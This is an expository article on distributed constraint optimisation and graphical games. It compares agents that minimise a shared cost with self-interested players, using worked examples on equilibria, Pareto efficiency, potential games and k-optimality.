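# Distributed constraint optimisation and graphical games: minimising a shared cost compared with self-interested play

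## What are a distributed constraint optimisation problem and a graphical game?

Distributed constraint optimisation problems and graphical games are mathematical models of a group of agents whose choices affect one another. An agent is anything that makes its own decisions, such as a sensor, a person or a program that manages somebody's calendar. Both models represent the group as a network and assign costs to combinations of neighbours' choices. In a distributed constraint optimisation problem (DCOP), the agents work together to minimise the total cost. In a graphical game, each agent, called a player, tries to minimise only its own cost.

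An example in *DCOP Games for Multi-agent Coordination* (Pearce, Maheswaran and Tambe, 2004) fits either model. Two agents have to meet at either 7:00 a.m. or 1:00 p.m., and each picks a time. The reward is 1 if both pick 7:00, 10 if both pick 1:00, and −100 if they pick different times. Subtracting each reward from 10 gives costs of 9, 0 and 110 respectively. Both agents always bear the same cost, so it hardly matters whether they care about the group or about themselves.

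It matters more when the one o'clock meeting suits one agent but makes the other miss lunch. Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues (2004), in *Taking DCOP to the Real World*, treat such conflicts as normal in an office. In their scheduling model, each attendee assigns its own values to an event and to keeping each time slot free. The organisation wants the schedule that maximises the sum of everyone's net gains, even though some attendees may well do badly under it.

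### The distributed constraint optimisation problem

Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh (2016), in *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*, define a DCOP as a tuple, that is, an ordered list of ingredients, $\langle A, X, D, F, \alpha \rangle$:

- $A$ is a finite set of agents.
- $X$ is a finite set of variables, each of which stands for one decision.
- $D$ holds a finite domain for each variable, meaning the values it can take.
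- $F$ is a set of cost functions, usually called constraints.
- $\alpha$ assigns each variable to the agent that controls it, and every agent controls at least one.

A constraint covers a few of the variables and gives a non-negative cost for every combination of their values. It can also forbid a combination outright. An assignment $\sigma$ gives every variable a value, and it counts as a solution if it contains no forbidden combination. The agents want the solution with the lowest global cost:

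$$\sigma^* = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{f_j \in F} f_j(\sigma_{x^j})$$

Here $\sigma_{x^j}$ is the part of the assignment that constraint $f_j$ covers. The meeting problem is close to the smallest possible DCOP. It has two agents, two variables, each with the domain {7:00, 1:00}, and one constraint with four entries. In the optimal solution, both agents pick 1:00, and the cost is 0.

In a slightly larger example from Fioretto and colleagues, four agents each control one two-valued variable. One constraint, $f_{123}$, covers the variables of agents 1, 2 and 3, and another, $f_{24}$, covers those of agents 2 and 4. The global cost is $f_{123}(x_1, x_2, x_3) + f_{24}(x_2, x_4)$. Describing it takes twelve numbers (eight for $f_{123}$ and four for $f_{24}$), whereas a single table over all four variables would need sixteen. Two agents are neighbours in the network if they share a constraint, so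 agent 4's only neighbour is agent 2, and the choices of agents 1 and 3 affect agent 4 only through agent 2's choice.

The problem is "distributed" because no agent knows all of it. Fioretto and colleagues list the usual assumptions: an agent knows the costs of only those constraints that involve its own variables, and it exchanges messages only with its neighbours. The agents therefore need a protocol, a set of rules for which messages each agent sends and how it chooses values for its variables. *Colosseum* (2026), a study of collusion among agents that run on large language models, still starts from the same five components, but with rewards to maximise instead of costs to minimise.

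### The graphical game

Kearns, Littman and Singh (2001) introduced graphical games in *Graphical Models for Game Theory* because the standard way to write down a game is impractical for large groups. It gives each player a table with one entry for every combination of everybody's actions. With $n$ players and two actions each, that is $2^n$ entries per player. But in many large groups, most players do not directly affect one another. Kearns and colleagues mention salespeople who compete with those in adjoining regions, and computers that balance their load with neighbouring machines on a network.

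A graphical game is a pair $(G, M)$, where $G$ is an undirected graph with one vertex for each player and $M$ is a set of payoff tables, one per player. The neighbourhood of player $i$, written $N(i)$, includes $i$ itself by convention. Player $i$'s payoff depends only on the actions of the players in $N(i)$, and the table $M_i$ lists it for every combination of those actions. If the neighbourhood has $k$ members with two actions each, the table has $2^k$ entries. For example, twenty players in a ring, each with two neighbours and two actions, need tables of eight entries, or 160 numbers altogether, whereas the ordinary format, which lists payoffs for every combination of all twenty players' actions, needs almost 21 million.

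The saving depends on the graph. Any game becomes a graphical game if every player is everyone's neighbour, but then the tables are as large as before. Kearns (2007), in the textbook chapter *Graphical Games*, points out that local payoffs need not produce local outcomes. If player $i$ is a neighbour of $j$, and $j$ of $k$, then $i$ and $k$ influence each other through $j$, so an equilibrium still requires coordination across the whole population. Later work has loosened the definition somewhat. *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (2022), for instance, allows any number of actions and uses directed graphs, in which influence can run one way only.

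Game theorists mostly write payoffs, which players maximise, while DCOP researchers mostly write costs, which agents minimise. The difference is only in notation, because costs can be converted to payoffs without changing how any player ranks its options. *A comparison of the notions of optimality in soft constraints and graphical games* (Apt, Rossi and Venable, 2008) does this by subtracting each cost from the largest cost in the problem.

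### Constraints that cost each agent something different

In the classical DCOP a constraint produces one number, and every agent involved bears it. Grinshpoun, Grubshtein and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetric Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, object that most real problems are not like this. People who attend the same meeting get different things out of it, and users of an electricity grid feel a price rise at peak hours according to how much they use. Their asymmetric DCOP (ADCOP) keeps the agents, variables and domains as they were and changes the constraints. A constraint that involves $k$ agents now returns a list of $k$ costs, one for each. The goal becomes

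$$\sigma^* = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{f_j \in F} \; \sum_{a_i \in \alpha(f_j)} f_j(\sigma_{x^j}, a_i)$$

where the inner sum runs over the agents that take part in constraint $f_j$. Call the amount that one agent pays, over all its constraints, its local cost. The global cost of an ADCOP is then simply the sum of the local costs.

In a symmetric DCOP, the global cost is generally not the sum of the agents' local costs, because it counts each constraint once, while the constraint appears in the local cost of every agent involved. In the four-agent network above, adding up the local costs would count $f_{123}$ three times and $f_{24}$ twice, which could shift the optimum. Anyone who rewrites a symmetric problem as an asymmetric one therefore has to divide each cost among the agents that share it. If every constraint involves exactly two agents, adding up the local costs doubles the global cost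 of every solution, so their ranking stays the same.

Grinshpoun and colleagues illustrate the ADCOP with two agents and a single constraint. Agent 1 chooses a or b, and agent 2 chooses x or y. Each cell gives the cost to agent 1, then the cost to agent 2, with the total in brackets.

| | Agent 2 plays x | Agent 2 plays y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 3, 4 (7) | 6, 1 (7) |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 7, 2 (9) | 5, 8 (13) |

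Outcomes ax and ay tie for the lowest total cost. In ax, agent 1 has a cost of 3 and agent 2 a cost of 4. In ay, their costs are 6 and 1.

A symmetric constraint cannot in general replace the new model, even with an added private charge for each agent that depends only on that agent's own choice. Grinshpoun and colleagues prove this, using their table as the counterexample. Suppose such a symmetric constraint existed. When agent 2 switches from x to y, agent 1's private charge stays the same, so any change in agent 1's cost must come from the shared part. The same holds for agent 2's cost when agent 1 switches. Now consider the two routes from ax to by. Through ay, the shared cost must rise by 3 (agent 1's cost goes from 3 to 6) and then by 7 (agent 2's goes from 1 to 8), a total rise of 10. Through bx, it must fall by 2 and then by 2 again, a total fall of 4. Both routes have the same start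 and end, so the total change in shared cost would have to be the same, which is a contradiction.

Another method does work, but it is clumsy. Maheswaran and colleagues had already given every attendee its own copy of a meeting's starting time, with a heavy penalty whenever two copies disagree, so that each agent's valuations could depend only on its own copies. Grinshpoun and colleagues apply the idea to their table with a penalty of 50. Agent 1 sets its own variable and a copy of agent 2's, and agent 2 does likewise. Suppose agent 1 chooses a and sets its copy of agent 2's variable to x, while agent 2 chooses y and sets its copy of agent 1's variable to b. Agent 1's cost is 3, agent 2's is 8 and the two mismatches add 100, for a total of 111. The four cells have become sixteen, only four of which describe possible outcomes. The simplest remedy is to add the two costs in each cell and solve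 an ordinary DCOP with the totals, but then the agents must disclose their costs, and they may have reasons not to.

### The same data, with different agents

An ADCOP and a graphical game contain the same information. To convert an ADCOP into a game, each agent becomes a player, its actions are the possible settings of its variables, and a single table over its neighbourhood gives its total cost from all its constraints. In the other direction, each player's table becomes a constraint over that player's neighbourhood in which only that player incurs a cost. The game can take more space to write down. In the four-agent network, agent 2 is everyone's neighbour, so as a player it needs a table of sixteen entries, although the two constraints behind that table have only eight and four.

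Grinshpoun and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but call the two models fundamentally different, because players in a game are self-interested, while agents in an ADCOP follow the protocol "even at the risk of personal degradation of gain". Fioretto and colleagues similarly distinguish cooperative teamwork, in which all agents optimise one global objective, from competitive teamwork, in which each agent or team optimises its own.

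The table of costs does not specify which kind of agent is present. That has to be assumed, and how safe the assumption is depends on who built the agents and for whom they act. Assuming that agents minimise the shared cost is reasonable for a field of sensors with one owner. It is less safe in meeting scheduling, because the organisation wants the best total while each calendar program works for a particular employee, who may mind a meeting at seven in the morning more than the organisation does.

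### What counts as a good outcome

The two models define a solution differently because their agents differ. The two-agent table is small enough to check every case by hand.

A best response is the action that gives an agent its lowest local cost while the others' actions stay fixed. If agent 2 plays x, agent 1's cost is 3 for a and 7 for b, so its best response is a. If agent 2 plays y, agent 1's cost is 6 for a and 5 for b, so its best response is b. Agent 2's best response to a is y, with a cost of 1 rather than 4, and its best response to b is x, with a cost of 2 rather than 8. Even in a larger network, an agent's best response in a graphical game depends only on its neighbours' actions, as *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2010) points out.

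A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which every agent plays a best response. Writing $c_i$ for the local cost of agent $i$, $s_i$ for its action and $s_{-i}$ for everyone else's, the condition is

$$c_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \le c_i(s_i', s_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$ and every alternative action $s_i'$. The meeting problem has two such outcomes. Whether the agents have settled on seven or on one o'clock, an agent that changes its time alone pays 110. The early meeting is an equilibrium even though both agents would rather have the late one.

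The asymmetric example has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which no player randomises. At ax, agent 2 can cut its cost from 4 to 1 by moving to y. At ay, agent 1 can cut its cost from 6 to 5 by moving to b. At by, agent 2 can go from 8 to 2 by returning to x, and at bx, agent 1 can go from 7 to 3 by returning to a. Exactly one agent has a reason to move at each outcome, and the moves form a cycle. By John Nash's 1951 theorem, every finite game has an equilibrium if players may choose their actions at random with fixed probabilities, and Kearns and colleagues note that this includes graphical games. The example must therefore have a mixed equilibrium, meaning one in which at least one player randomises.

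A local optimum is defined by the same single-agent moves, but using the global cost. It is an outcome whose total no agent can lower by changing its own choice. At both ax and ay, a switch by agent 2 leaves the total at 7, and a switch by agent 1 raises it, to 9 from ax and 13 from ay. Both are therefore local optima, and they are also global optima because no other outcome has a lower total. Neither bx nor by is a local optimum, because agent 1 can lower the total from 9 to 7 at bx and either agent can lower it at by.

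The two ways of judging differ at ay. By moving to b, agent 1 would lower its own cost by 1 and raise agent 2's by 7. A self-interested agent 1 moves, while one that follows a protocol for minimising the total stays and bears a cost of 6. The two optima, ax and ay, have the same total, but the agents would hardly be indifferent between them, since agent 1's cost is twice as high at ay as at ax. A protocol therefore needs a tie-breaking rule, which determines who bears the larger share.

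An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome is better for some agent and worse for none. In the example, ax and ay are efficient. The outcome bx is not, because ay lowers agent 1's cost from 7 to 6 and agent 2's from 2 to 1. The outcome by is not efficient either, because both agents have lower costs at ax. An outcome with the lowest sum of local costs is always Pareto efficient, because any outcome that was better for some agent and worse for none would have a lower sum.

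The converse is false, and there is no general link between efficiency and equilibrium. Apt and colleagues show this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gains 3, and if neither does, each gains 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 4. Not cooperating is the best response to either choice, so the only equilibrium is for neither to cooperate. That outcome has the smallest total, 2, and is the only one of the four that is not Pareto efficient. The two outcomes in which only one player cooperates are efficient, but their total is 4, less than the 6 from mutual cooperation.

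DCOP researchers call their agents cooperative, but the word has another meaning in game theory. Cooperative game theory studies which coalitions self-interested players will form when they can make binding agreements, and how the members will divide what they gain. In the two-agent example, leaving randomisation aside, agent 1 can keep its cost to at most 6 by playing a, whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 can keep its cost to at most 4 by playing x. Together they can get the total down to 7, which is 3 less than the 10 they can guarantee separately. If they can pay one another, a coalition theorist would ask how they split that saving, given that neither will accept terms that leave it worse off than acting alone. DCOP agents do not bargain over the split, and their protocol commits them to the lowest total cost, however unevenly it is divided between them.

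## When is the outcome with the lowest total cost also an equilibrium?

In the meeting problem, the best outcome for the group was also an equilibrium, but in the two-agent table with unequal costs, neither of the two best outcomes was. The results differ because of how the constraints assign costs to the agents. If every constraint gives all the agents in it the same cost, every outcome with the lowest global cost is a pure Nash equilibrium, however large the network is. If the costs differ, this is not guaranteed.

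### Turning a DCOP into a game

Apt, Rossi and Venable (2007), in *Comparing the notions of optimality in CP-nets, strategic games and soft constraints*, convert a DCOP into a graphical game. Each variable becomes a player whose actions are the values in its domain. A player's cost is the sum of the full costs of the constraints that cover its variable. In the four-agent network described earlier, players 1 and 3 each have cost $f_{123}$, player 4 has cost $f_{24}$, and player 2 has cost $f_{123} + f_{24}$.

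Apt and colleagues prove that every optimal solution of the DCOP is a Nash equilibrium of this game. As they acknowledge, Maheswaran, Pearce and Tambe had already obtained the result for DCOPs in 2004. The proof is short. Write $C(s)$ for the global cost of outcome $s$ and $F_i$ for the constraints that cover player $i$'s variable. The global cost then splits into two parts:

$$C(s) = \underbrace{\sum_{f \in F_i} f(s)}_{c_i(s)} + \underbrace{\sum_{f \notin F_i} f(s)}_{r_i(s_{-i})}$$

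The left part is player $i$'s local cost. The right part does not involve $i$'s variable, so it stays the same when $i$ alone changes its action from $s_i$ to $s_i'$. Therefore

$$C(s_i', s_{-i}) - C(s_i, s_{-i}) = c_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - c_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

An optimal outcome must be an equilibrium. If a player could lower its own cost by moving alone, the global cost would fall by the same amount, which is impossible because it is already at its minimum. The argument also works for an agent that controls several variables, provided it counts each of its constraints only once.

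An exact potential is a function that, whenever one player moves, changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. A game that has one is an exact potential game. Chapman, Rogers and colleagues use this concept to analyse DCOPs in *A unifying framework for iterative approximate best–response algorithms*. They treat each constraint as a small game in which all participants receive the same payoff, and that payoff is a potential for the small game. The sum of these potentials over all constraints is the global cost (or reward), which is therefore a potential for the whole network.

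A game derived from a DCOP therefore always has a pure equilibrium, because one of its finitely many outcomes must have the lowest total cost, although graphical games in general need not have one. The pure equilibria of such a game are exactly the local optima of the DCOP, since a change by one agent lowers that agent's own cost exactly when it lowers the total cost. Search algorithms in which agents improve their choices one at a time can therefore stop at equilibria.

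The potential is the global cost, not the sum of the players' local costs. Chapman and colleagues give an example with three agents, A, B and C, who each choose black or white. C has one constraint with A and another with B, and each constraint yields a reward of 1 if its two agents choose different colours. Suppose A and C are black and B is white. A receives 0, B and C each receive 1, and the global reward is 1. If A turns white, its payoff and the global reward each rise by 1. C's payoff also rises by 1, so the sum of the three payoffs rises by 2.

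The equilibrium theorem relies on the costs being added. Apt and colleagues show that it can fail for "fuzzy" constraints, which score each combination between 0 and 1 and rate a whole solution by its lowest score. In their example, x, y and z each choose a or b. The constraint between x and y scores 0.9 if they match and 0.6 if they differ. The constraint between y and z scores 0.2 if z plays b and 0.1 otherwise. Every outcome in which z plays b therefore has the best possible overall score, 0.2, even if x and y differ. But when they differ, x can raise its own payoff from 0.6 to 0.9 by switching, so the outcome is optimal but not an equilibrium.

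Forbidden combinations act as infinite costs. If a DCOP has at least one solution, its optima are still equilibria, but an equilibrium may not be a solution. *Comparing the Notions of Optimality in Strategic Games and Soft Constraints*, by Apt, Rossi and Venable, gives an example with three variables in a chain, where each of the two constraints allows only the combination aa. The only solution is for all three players to choose a. But if all three choose b, no player can satisfy a constraint by moving alone, so none has a reason to move.

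### Equilibria that are not optimal

The converse of the theorem is false even when all costs are finite. The seven o'clock meeting is one counterexample, although both agents there would have preferred to meet at one o'clock. In another example, from Apt and colleagues, the agents disagree about which equilibrium is better. Player x has a private cost of 2 for a and 1 for b. Player y has a private cost of 4 for a and 7 for b. They also share a constraint that costs nothing if their choices match and 10 if they differ. Each cell below gives the cost to x, then the cost to y, with the global cost in brackets.

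| | y plays a | y plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **x plays a** | 2, 4 (6) | 12, 17 (19) |
| **x plays b** | 11, 14 (15) | 1, 7 (8) |

The numbers in brackets include the shared cost of 10 only once. A private cost is a constraint that covers one variable, so the problem is still an ordinary symmetric DCOP.

Both aa and bb are equilibria. At bb, moving alone would raise x's cost from 1 to 12, or y's from 7 to 14. Only aa is optimal, with a global cost of 6 compared with 8 at bb. However, x's own cost is 2 at aa and only 1 at bb. A cooperative x accepts the extra cost of 1 because y's cost is 3 lower at aa, while a self-interested x would prefer bb. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, so Pareto efficiency cannot be used to choose between them.

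So even with symmetric constraints, the theorem guarantees only that agents at an optimum will stay there if they become selfish, not that selfish agents will reach an optimum or would choose it over another equilibrium.

### An optimum that is worse for everyone

Apt and colleagues also claim that every optimal solution of the DCOP is Pareto efficient in the game their mapping produces. This is false when constraints cover different numbers of agents. Suppose that x and y each have a private cost of 0 for a and 2 for b, and share a constraint that costs 3 if both play a, 0 if both play b and 10 if they differ.

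| | y plays a | y plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **x plays a** | 3, 3 (3) | 10, 12 (12) |
| **x plays b** | 12, 10 (12) | 2, 2 (4) |

The optimum is aa, with a global cost of 3. Each player has a cost of 3 there but only 2 at bb, the other equilibrium, where the global cost is 4. The optimum is an equilibrium, as the theorem requires, but it is not Pareto efficient, because both players are better off at bb.

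The published proof starts from an outcome that is not Pareto efficient, so some alternative lowers the cost of certain players and raises nobody's. From this it concludes that the alternative must also have a lower global cost. That doesn't follow, because the same reduction in a shared constraint can be counted for more than one player. When x and y move from aa to bb, the cost of their shared constraint falls by 3 and each player's private costs rise by 2, so each player's total falls by 1. The DCOP counts the shared constraint only once but includes both players' private costs, so the global cost rises by 1. The paper's online record shows a last revision in April 2008 and notes no correction.

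The claim does hold if all constraints cover the same number of agents. With $|f|$ for the number of agents in constraint $f$, the sum of the local costs is

$$\sum_i c_i(s) = \sum_{f \in F} |f|\, f(s)$$

If every $|f|$ equals the same number $m$, the sum of the local costs is $m$ times the global cost. An optimum then minimises both, and any outcome that minimises the sum of the local costs is Pareto efficient. This covers the many DCOP studies that use only constraints between pairs of agents. If agents also have private costs, an optimum may not be Pareto efficient. Such costs are fairly common in scheduling, where people have preferences about their own time.

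If each constraint's cost is split equally among its agents, the local costs add up to the global cost and every optimum is Pareto efficient, but an optimum may no longer be an equilibrium. Suppose x has a private cost of 0 for a and 3 for b, and shares a constraint with y that costs 4 if x plays a and 0 if x plays b, whatever y does. The optimum is for x to play b, which gives a global cost of 3 instead of 4. Under an equal split, x's local cost is 2 for a and 3 for b, so it plays a. Assigning the full 4 to x makes b its better choice, but the same cost is then counted again for y. So when constraints involve different numbers of agents, neither method guarantees that an optimum is both an equilibrium and Pareto efficient.

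Apt and colleagues also describe a "global" mapping that gives both, which sets every player's cost to the total cost. An outcome is then optimal exactly when it is both an equilibrium and Pareto efficient. But each player's cost now depends on everyone's choices, so the tables are no longer compact, which was the reason for using the network. Inferior equilibria also remain. In the meeting problem, for example, there is only one constraint, so the two mappings produce the same game.

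### When several agents can move together

At seven o'clock, one agent cannot improve the schedule, but two agents who change their times together can. DCOP researchers call an outcome k-optimal if no group of up to $k$ agents can lower the global cost by changing their choices together. In a game derived from a DCOP, the 1-optimal outcomes are the pure Nash equilibria. With $n$ agents in all, the n-optimal outcomes are the global optima. The sets are nested, because if no group of up to three agents can lower the cost, no pair can either. Pearce and colleagues prove that a global optimum is k-optimal for every $k$.

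Pearce, Maheswaran and Tambe, in *Graph-Based Bounds on k-Optimal Joint-Action Sets for Multiple Agents*, illustrate the idea with an example that uses rewards. Three agents in a chain each choose 0 or 1. Agents 1 and 2 earn 10 together if both choose 0 and 5 if both choose 1. Agents 2 and 3 earn 20 if both choose 0 and 11 if both choose 1. A pair earns nothing if its choices differ. If everyone chooses 1, the total reward is 16, and any agent that switches alone reduces it. But if agents 2 and 3 switch together, they lose the 5 that agent 2 earned with agent 1 and gain 9 between themselves, which brings the total to 20. Agent 1 then does best by switching too, which raises the total to the optimum of 30.

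For $k$ of 2 or more, k-optimality is a test for cooperative agents, because it tests whether a group can lower the total cost, regardless of whether each member would want to take part. In the example with private costs, x and y can lower the global cost from 8 to 6 by moving from bb to aa, so bb is not 2-optimal, even though a selfish x would refuse to make that move.

For groups of selfish players, game theorists use a different concept, the strong equilibrium, which is an outcome where no coalition can make a joint move that benefits at least one member and harms none. Chapman and colleagues point out that a strong equilibrium may not exist, while an n-optimal outcome always does. They also claim that any strong equilibrium of a DCOP game is n-optimal, but bb is a counterexample. It is a strong equilibrium because neither player gains by moving alone and x loses if both move, but its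 global cost is not the lowest.

### How many equilibria can there be?

A larger $k$ leaves fewer k-optimal outcomes at which a group can get stuck. Pearce and colleagues used the theory of error-correcting codes to bound the number of these outcomes without knowing the costs. They assume that every group has a single best joint response to whatever the other agents do. Any two k-optimal outcomes must then differ in the choices of more than $k$ agents, much as the valid words of a code must differ in enough places for a receiver to tell them apart after an error.

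One of the resulting limits is that $n$ agents with $q$ actions each have at most $q^{n-k}$ k-optimal outcomes. Once the actions of all but $k$ agents are fixed, the remaining $k$ have one best joint response, so at most one k-optimal outcome is compatible with those fixed actions. There are $q^{n-k}$ ways to fix them. For three agents with two actions each and $k = 1$, the limit is 4 out of 8 outcomes.

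The network can lower this limit further. In the three-agent chain, agents 1 and 3 respond only to agent 2. Once agent 2 has chosen, each of the others has a single best response, so there is at most one equilibrium for each of agent 2's two actions. This lowers the limit from 4 to 2, and the example reaches it, with one equilibrium at 0 and another at 1. Pearce and colleagues extend this reasoning to larger networks. In a network with ten agents and 21 of the 45 possible links, the limit on 1-optimal outcomes drops from 512 to 34.

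For $k = 1$ the argument uses only the players' best responses, so it covers pure Nash equilibria in any graphical game, including games with unequal costs. The assumption that there are no ties is essential, because if every outcome had the same cost, all of them would be optimal and no limit below the total number of outcomes could hold. A limit on the number of equilibria also does not determine how good they are.

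There are also guarantees about quality. Bowring, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *On K-optimal Distributed Constraint Optimization Algorithms*, explain them with five agents, each pair of which shares a constraint with non-negative rewards. Suppose that one outcome is 3-optimal with reward $R$, and that the global optimum has reward $R^*$ and differs from it in all five choices. There are ten ways to choose three agents and switch them to their optimal actions, and none of these switches can raise the reward above $R$. Over the ten cases, each constraint has both of its agents switched three times and neither switched once. In the other six cases one agent has switched and the other has not, and the reward is at least zero. Adding up the ten cases gives

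$$10R \ge 3R^* + R$$

so $R$ is at least a third of $R^*$. If the lowest possible reward on each constraint is known to be at least half of the highest, the six mixed cases contribute at least another $3R^*$, and the guarantee rises to two thirds. With $k = 1$, no case has both agents of a constraint switched, so the argument guarantees nothing for an ordinary equilibrium unless something is known about the range of rewards.

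Higher values of $k$ require more agents to exchange messages before they move. In small random problems with twelve agents, Pearce and colleagues found that the 2-optimal outcomes were better on average than the 1-optimal ones. They caution that the difference between the two sets does not directly predict how much an algorithm will gain, because the algorithm may not reach all the outcomes in a set equally often.

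### Games that do not come from a shared cost

Not every graphical game can come from a symmetric DCOP. When costs are additive, the resulting game must have an exact potential. In their paper on strategic games, Apt and colleagues give a different reason, which is that the mapping always assigns equal payoffs to two players with the same neighbours. Their own fuzzy example contradicts this, since x and z both have y as their only neighbour, yet at one outcome x receives 0.4 and z receives 0.3.

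The two-agent table with unequal costs has no potential, because the changes in the movers' costs do not sum to zero over a full cycle of moves, as changes in a potential must. For the same reason, no symmetric constraint with private charges could replace the table.

In *Graphical potential games*, Babichenko and Tamuz (2014) work out exactly which graphical games have a potential. If players $i$ and $j$ are not neighbours, the amount that $i$ gains or loses by switching actions cannot depend on $j$'s action. This amount equals the change in the potential, so that change cannot depend on $j$'s action either. Babichenko and Tamuz treat the potential as the logarithm of a probability distribution, in which non-neighbours' actions are therefore independent once everyone else's actions are known. The Hammersley–Clifford theorem then implies that the potential is a sum of terms that each involve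 only a clique, a group of players who are all neighbours of one another.

In terms of costs, their result is that a graphical game has an exact potential if and only if every player's cost has the form

$$c_i(s) = \sum_{K \ni i} \phi_K(s_K) + g_i(s_{N(i) \setminus \{i\}})$$

The sum runs over the cliques $K$ that contain player $i$, and each $\phi_K$ is a cost that all members of the clique bear equally. These terms are the constraints of a symmetric DCOP. The extra term $g_i$ depends only on the actions of $i$'s neighbours. Player $i$ cannot influence it, so it never changes $i$'s best response or the game's equilibria, but it can change which outcome has the lowest sum of local costs. A potential therefore does not guarantee that the outcome with the lowest total cost is an equilibrium, although that outcome is one if it also minimises the potential.

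Apt and colleagues map games to constraint problems without totalling costs across players. Each player has one constraint, over that player and its neighbours, which returns a list with the player's own cost in its place and zeros for everyone else. Combining the constraints gives a list of all the players' costs, and one list is better than another only if it is lower in some place and higher in none. The optimal solutions are exactly the Pareto efficient outcomes of the game. If further constraints forbid every outcome in which a player is not playing a best response, the optimal solutions are instead the equilibria for which no other equilibrium lowers one player's cost without raising another's.

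In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome with the lowest total cost is not an equilibrium, because the only equilibrium is also the only outcome that is not Pareto efficient.

Yet the game has an exact potential. Apt and colleagues turn its payoffs into costs by subtracting each from 10. Whatever the other player does, a player who stops cooperating lowers its own cost by 1, so the number of players who cooperate is an exact potential. Yildiz's lecture slides, *Potential Games* (2024), give the equivalent potential in payoffs for a version of the game with slightly different numbers.

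| Outcome | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 | Potential | Sum of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 7 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 10 | 6 | 1 | 16 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 6 | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| Neither cooperates | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 |

The formula from Babichenko and Tamuz explains why the potential is lowest where the sum of costs is highest. Each player has a private cost of 1 for cooperating, plus a term $g_i$ that is 6 if the other player cooperates and 9 if not. A selfish player saves the 1 and ignores the 3 that its choice adds to the other's cost. Agents that minimise the sum of the costs count both and cooperate, although each could then pay 6 instead of 7 by breaking the protocol alone.

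## Why can a cooperative agent accept a higher cost for itself?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperating player accepts a higher cost only in comparison with breaking the protocol alone. Its cost is 7 if both players cooperate, 6 if it alone breaks the protocol, and 9 if neither cooperates.

### Higher than what?

At the optimum, an agent often has a higher cost than it would in some other outcome, whether costs are symmetric or asymmetric. In the earlier example with private costs, x has a cost of 2 at the optimum aa but would have a cost of only 1 at bb. The only exception is an optimum that minimises every agent's own cost, as the one o'clock meeting did.

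An agent may also accept a higher cost than its best response would give it, so it could lower its cost by changing only its own choice. At an optimum, this can happen only when costs are asymmetric, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because every optimum of a symmetric DCOP is an equilibrium.

An agent may also bear more than its baseline cost, the local cost it would bear if all agents acted selfishly. With symmetric costs, this depends on which equilibrium selfish agents would reach. Cooperation raises x's cost by 1 if x and y would otherwise have settled on bb, but leaves it unchanged if they would have settled on aa anyway.

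In *Cooperation Mechanism for a Network Game*, Grubshtein and Meisels compare cooperation with selfish play by measuring each agent's "cost of cooperation". This is the lowest gain the agent could get in any equilibrium minus the lowest gain it could get from a solution that is best for the group. They call a game a cooperation game if some solution leaves no agent with a positive cost of cooperation. This condition is lenient because it compares each agent's result with its own worst equilibrium. Every game derived from a symmetric DCOP meets this condition because the optima are themselves equilibria. In the example, x's cost of cooperation is zero even if selfish play would have led to bb.

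An agent can have a higher cost at the optimum than in some equilibria even when costs are symmetric, but it can have a higher cost than in every equilibrium only when costs are asymmetric.

### Paying more so that others save

If agent $i$ in an ADCOP changes its action and takes the group from outcome $s$ to outcome $s'$, the total falls exactly when

$$c_i(s') - c_i(s) < \sum_{j \in N(i) \setminus \{i\}} \big[ c_j(s) - c_j(s') \big]$$

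The left side is the increase in the agent's own cost, and the right side is the decrease in its neighbours' total cost. A selfish agent moves only if its own cost falls, while a cooperative agent moves whenever the inequality holds. The cooperative agent therefore accepts a higher cost for itself if its neighbours' total cost falls by more.

The two-agent table contains such a move. At outcome by, agent 1 has a cost of 5 and agent 2 has a cost of 8. If agent 1 switches to a, its own cost rises to 6 but agent 2's falls to 1, so the total falls from 13 to 7. As Grinshpoun and colleagues point out, agents that look only at their own costs never make a move like this, so the group can settle on an outcome whose total cost one agent could still lower. In a symmetric DCOP, an agent that moves alone never faces this trade-off.

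To find out whether agent 1 also loses compared with selfish play, one needs the table's mixed equilibrium. Let agent 1 play a with probability $p$. Agent 2 randomises only if x and y have the same expected cost:

$$4p + 2(1-p) = p + 8(1-p)$$

This gives $p = 2/3$. Let agent 2 play x with probability $q$. Agent 1 is indifferent between a and b if

$$3q + 6(1-q) = 7q + 5(1-q)$$

which gives $q = 1/5$. The expected costs are then 5.4 for agent 1 and about 3.33 for agent 2. These are also the lowest expected costs that each agent can guarantee on its own. Agent 1, for instance, has an expected cost of 5.4 whatever agent 2 does if it plays a with probability 2/5.

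| | Cost to agent 1 | Cost to agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mixed equilibrium** | 5.4 | 3.33 | 8.73 |
| **ax** | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| **ay** | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| **Fair coin between ax and ay** | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7 |

Agent 2 is worse off at the optimum ax than in the selfish equilibrium, and agent 1 is worse off at the optimum ay. But if the agents toss a fair coin to choose between the two optima, both have a lower expected cost than in the equilibrium. A biased coin also benefits both agents as long as the probability of ax is between 1/5 and 7/9.

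Selfish agents could not rely on this arrangement, because neither optimum is an equilibrium. Both agents do better on average only if each sticks to the result when it loses the toss.

### How much does the group gain?

The case for asking agents to accept losses is stronger when selfish play greatly raises the shared cost. One measure of this is the price of anarchy, which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case equilibria*, define as the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, use the best equilibrium instead and call the ratio the price of stability. They reason that a protocol can often propose an outcome to the agents, and the best equilibrium is the best proposal from which no single agent would defect.

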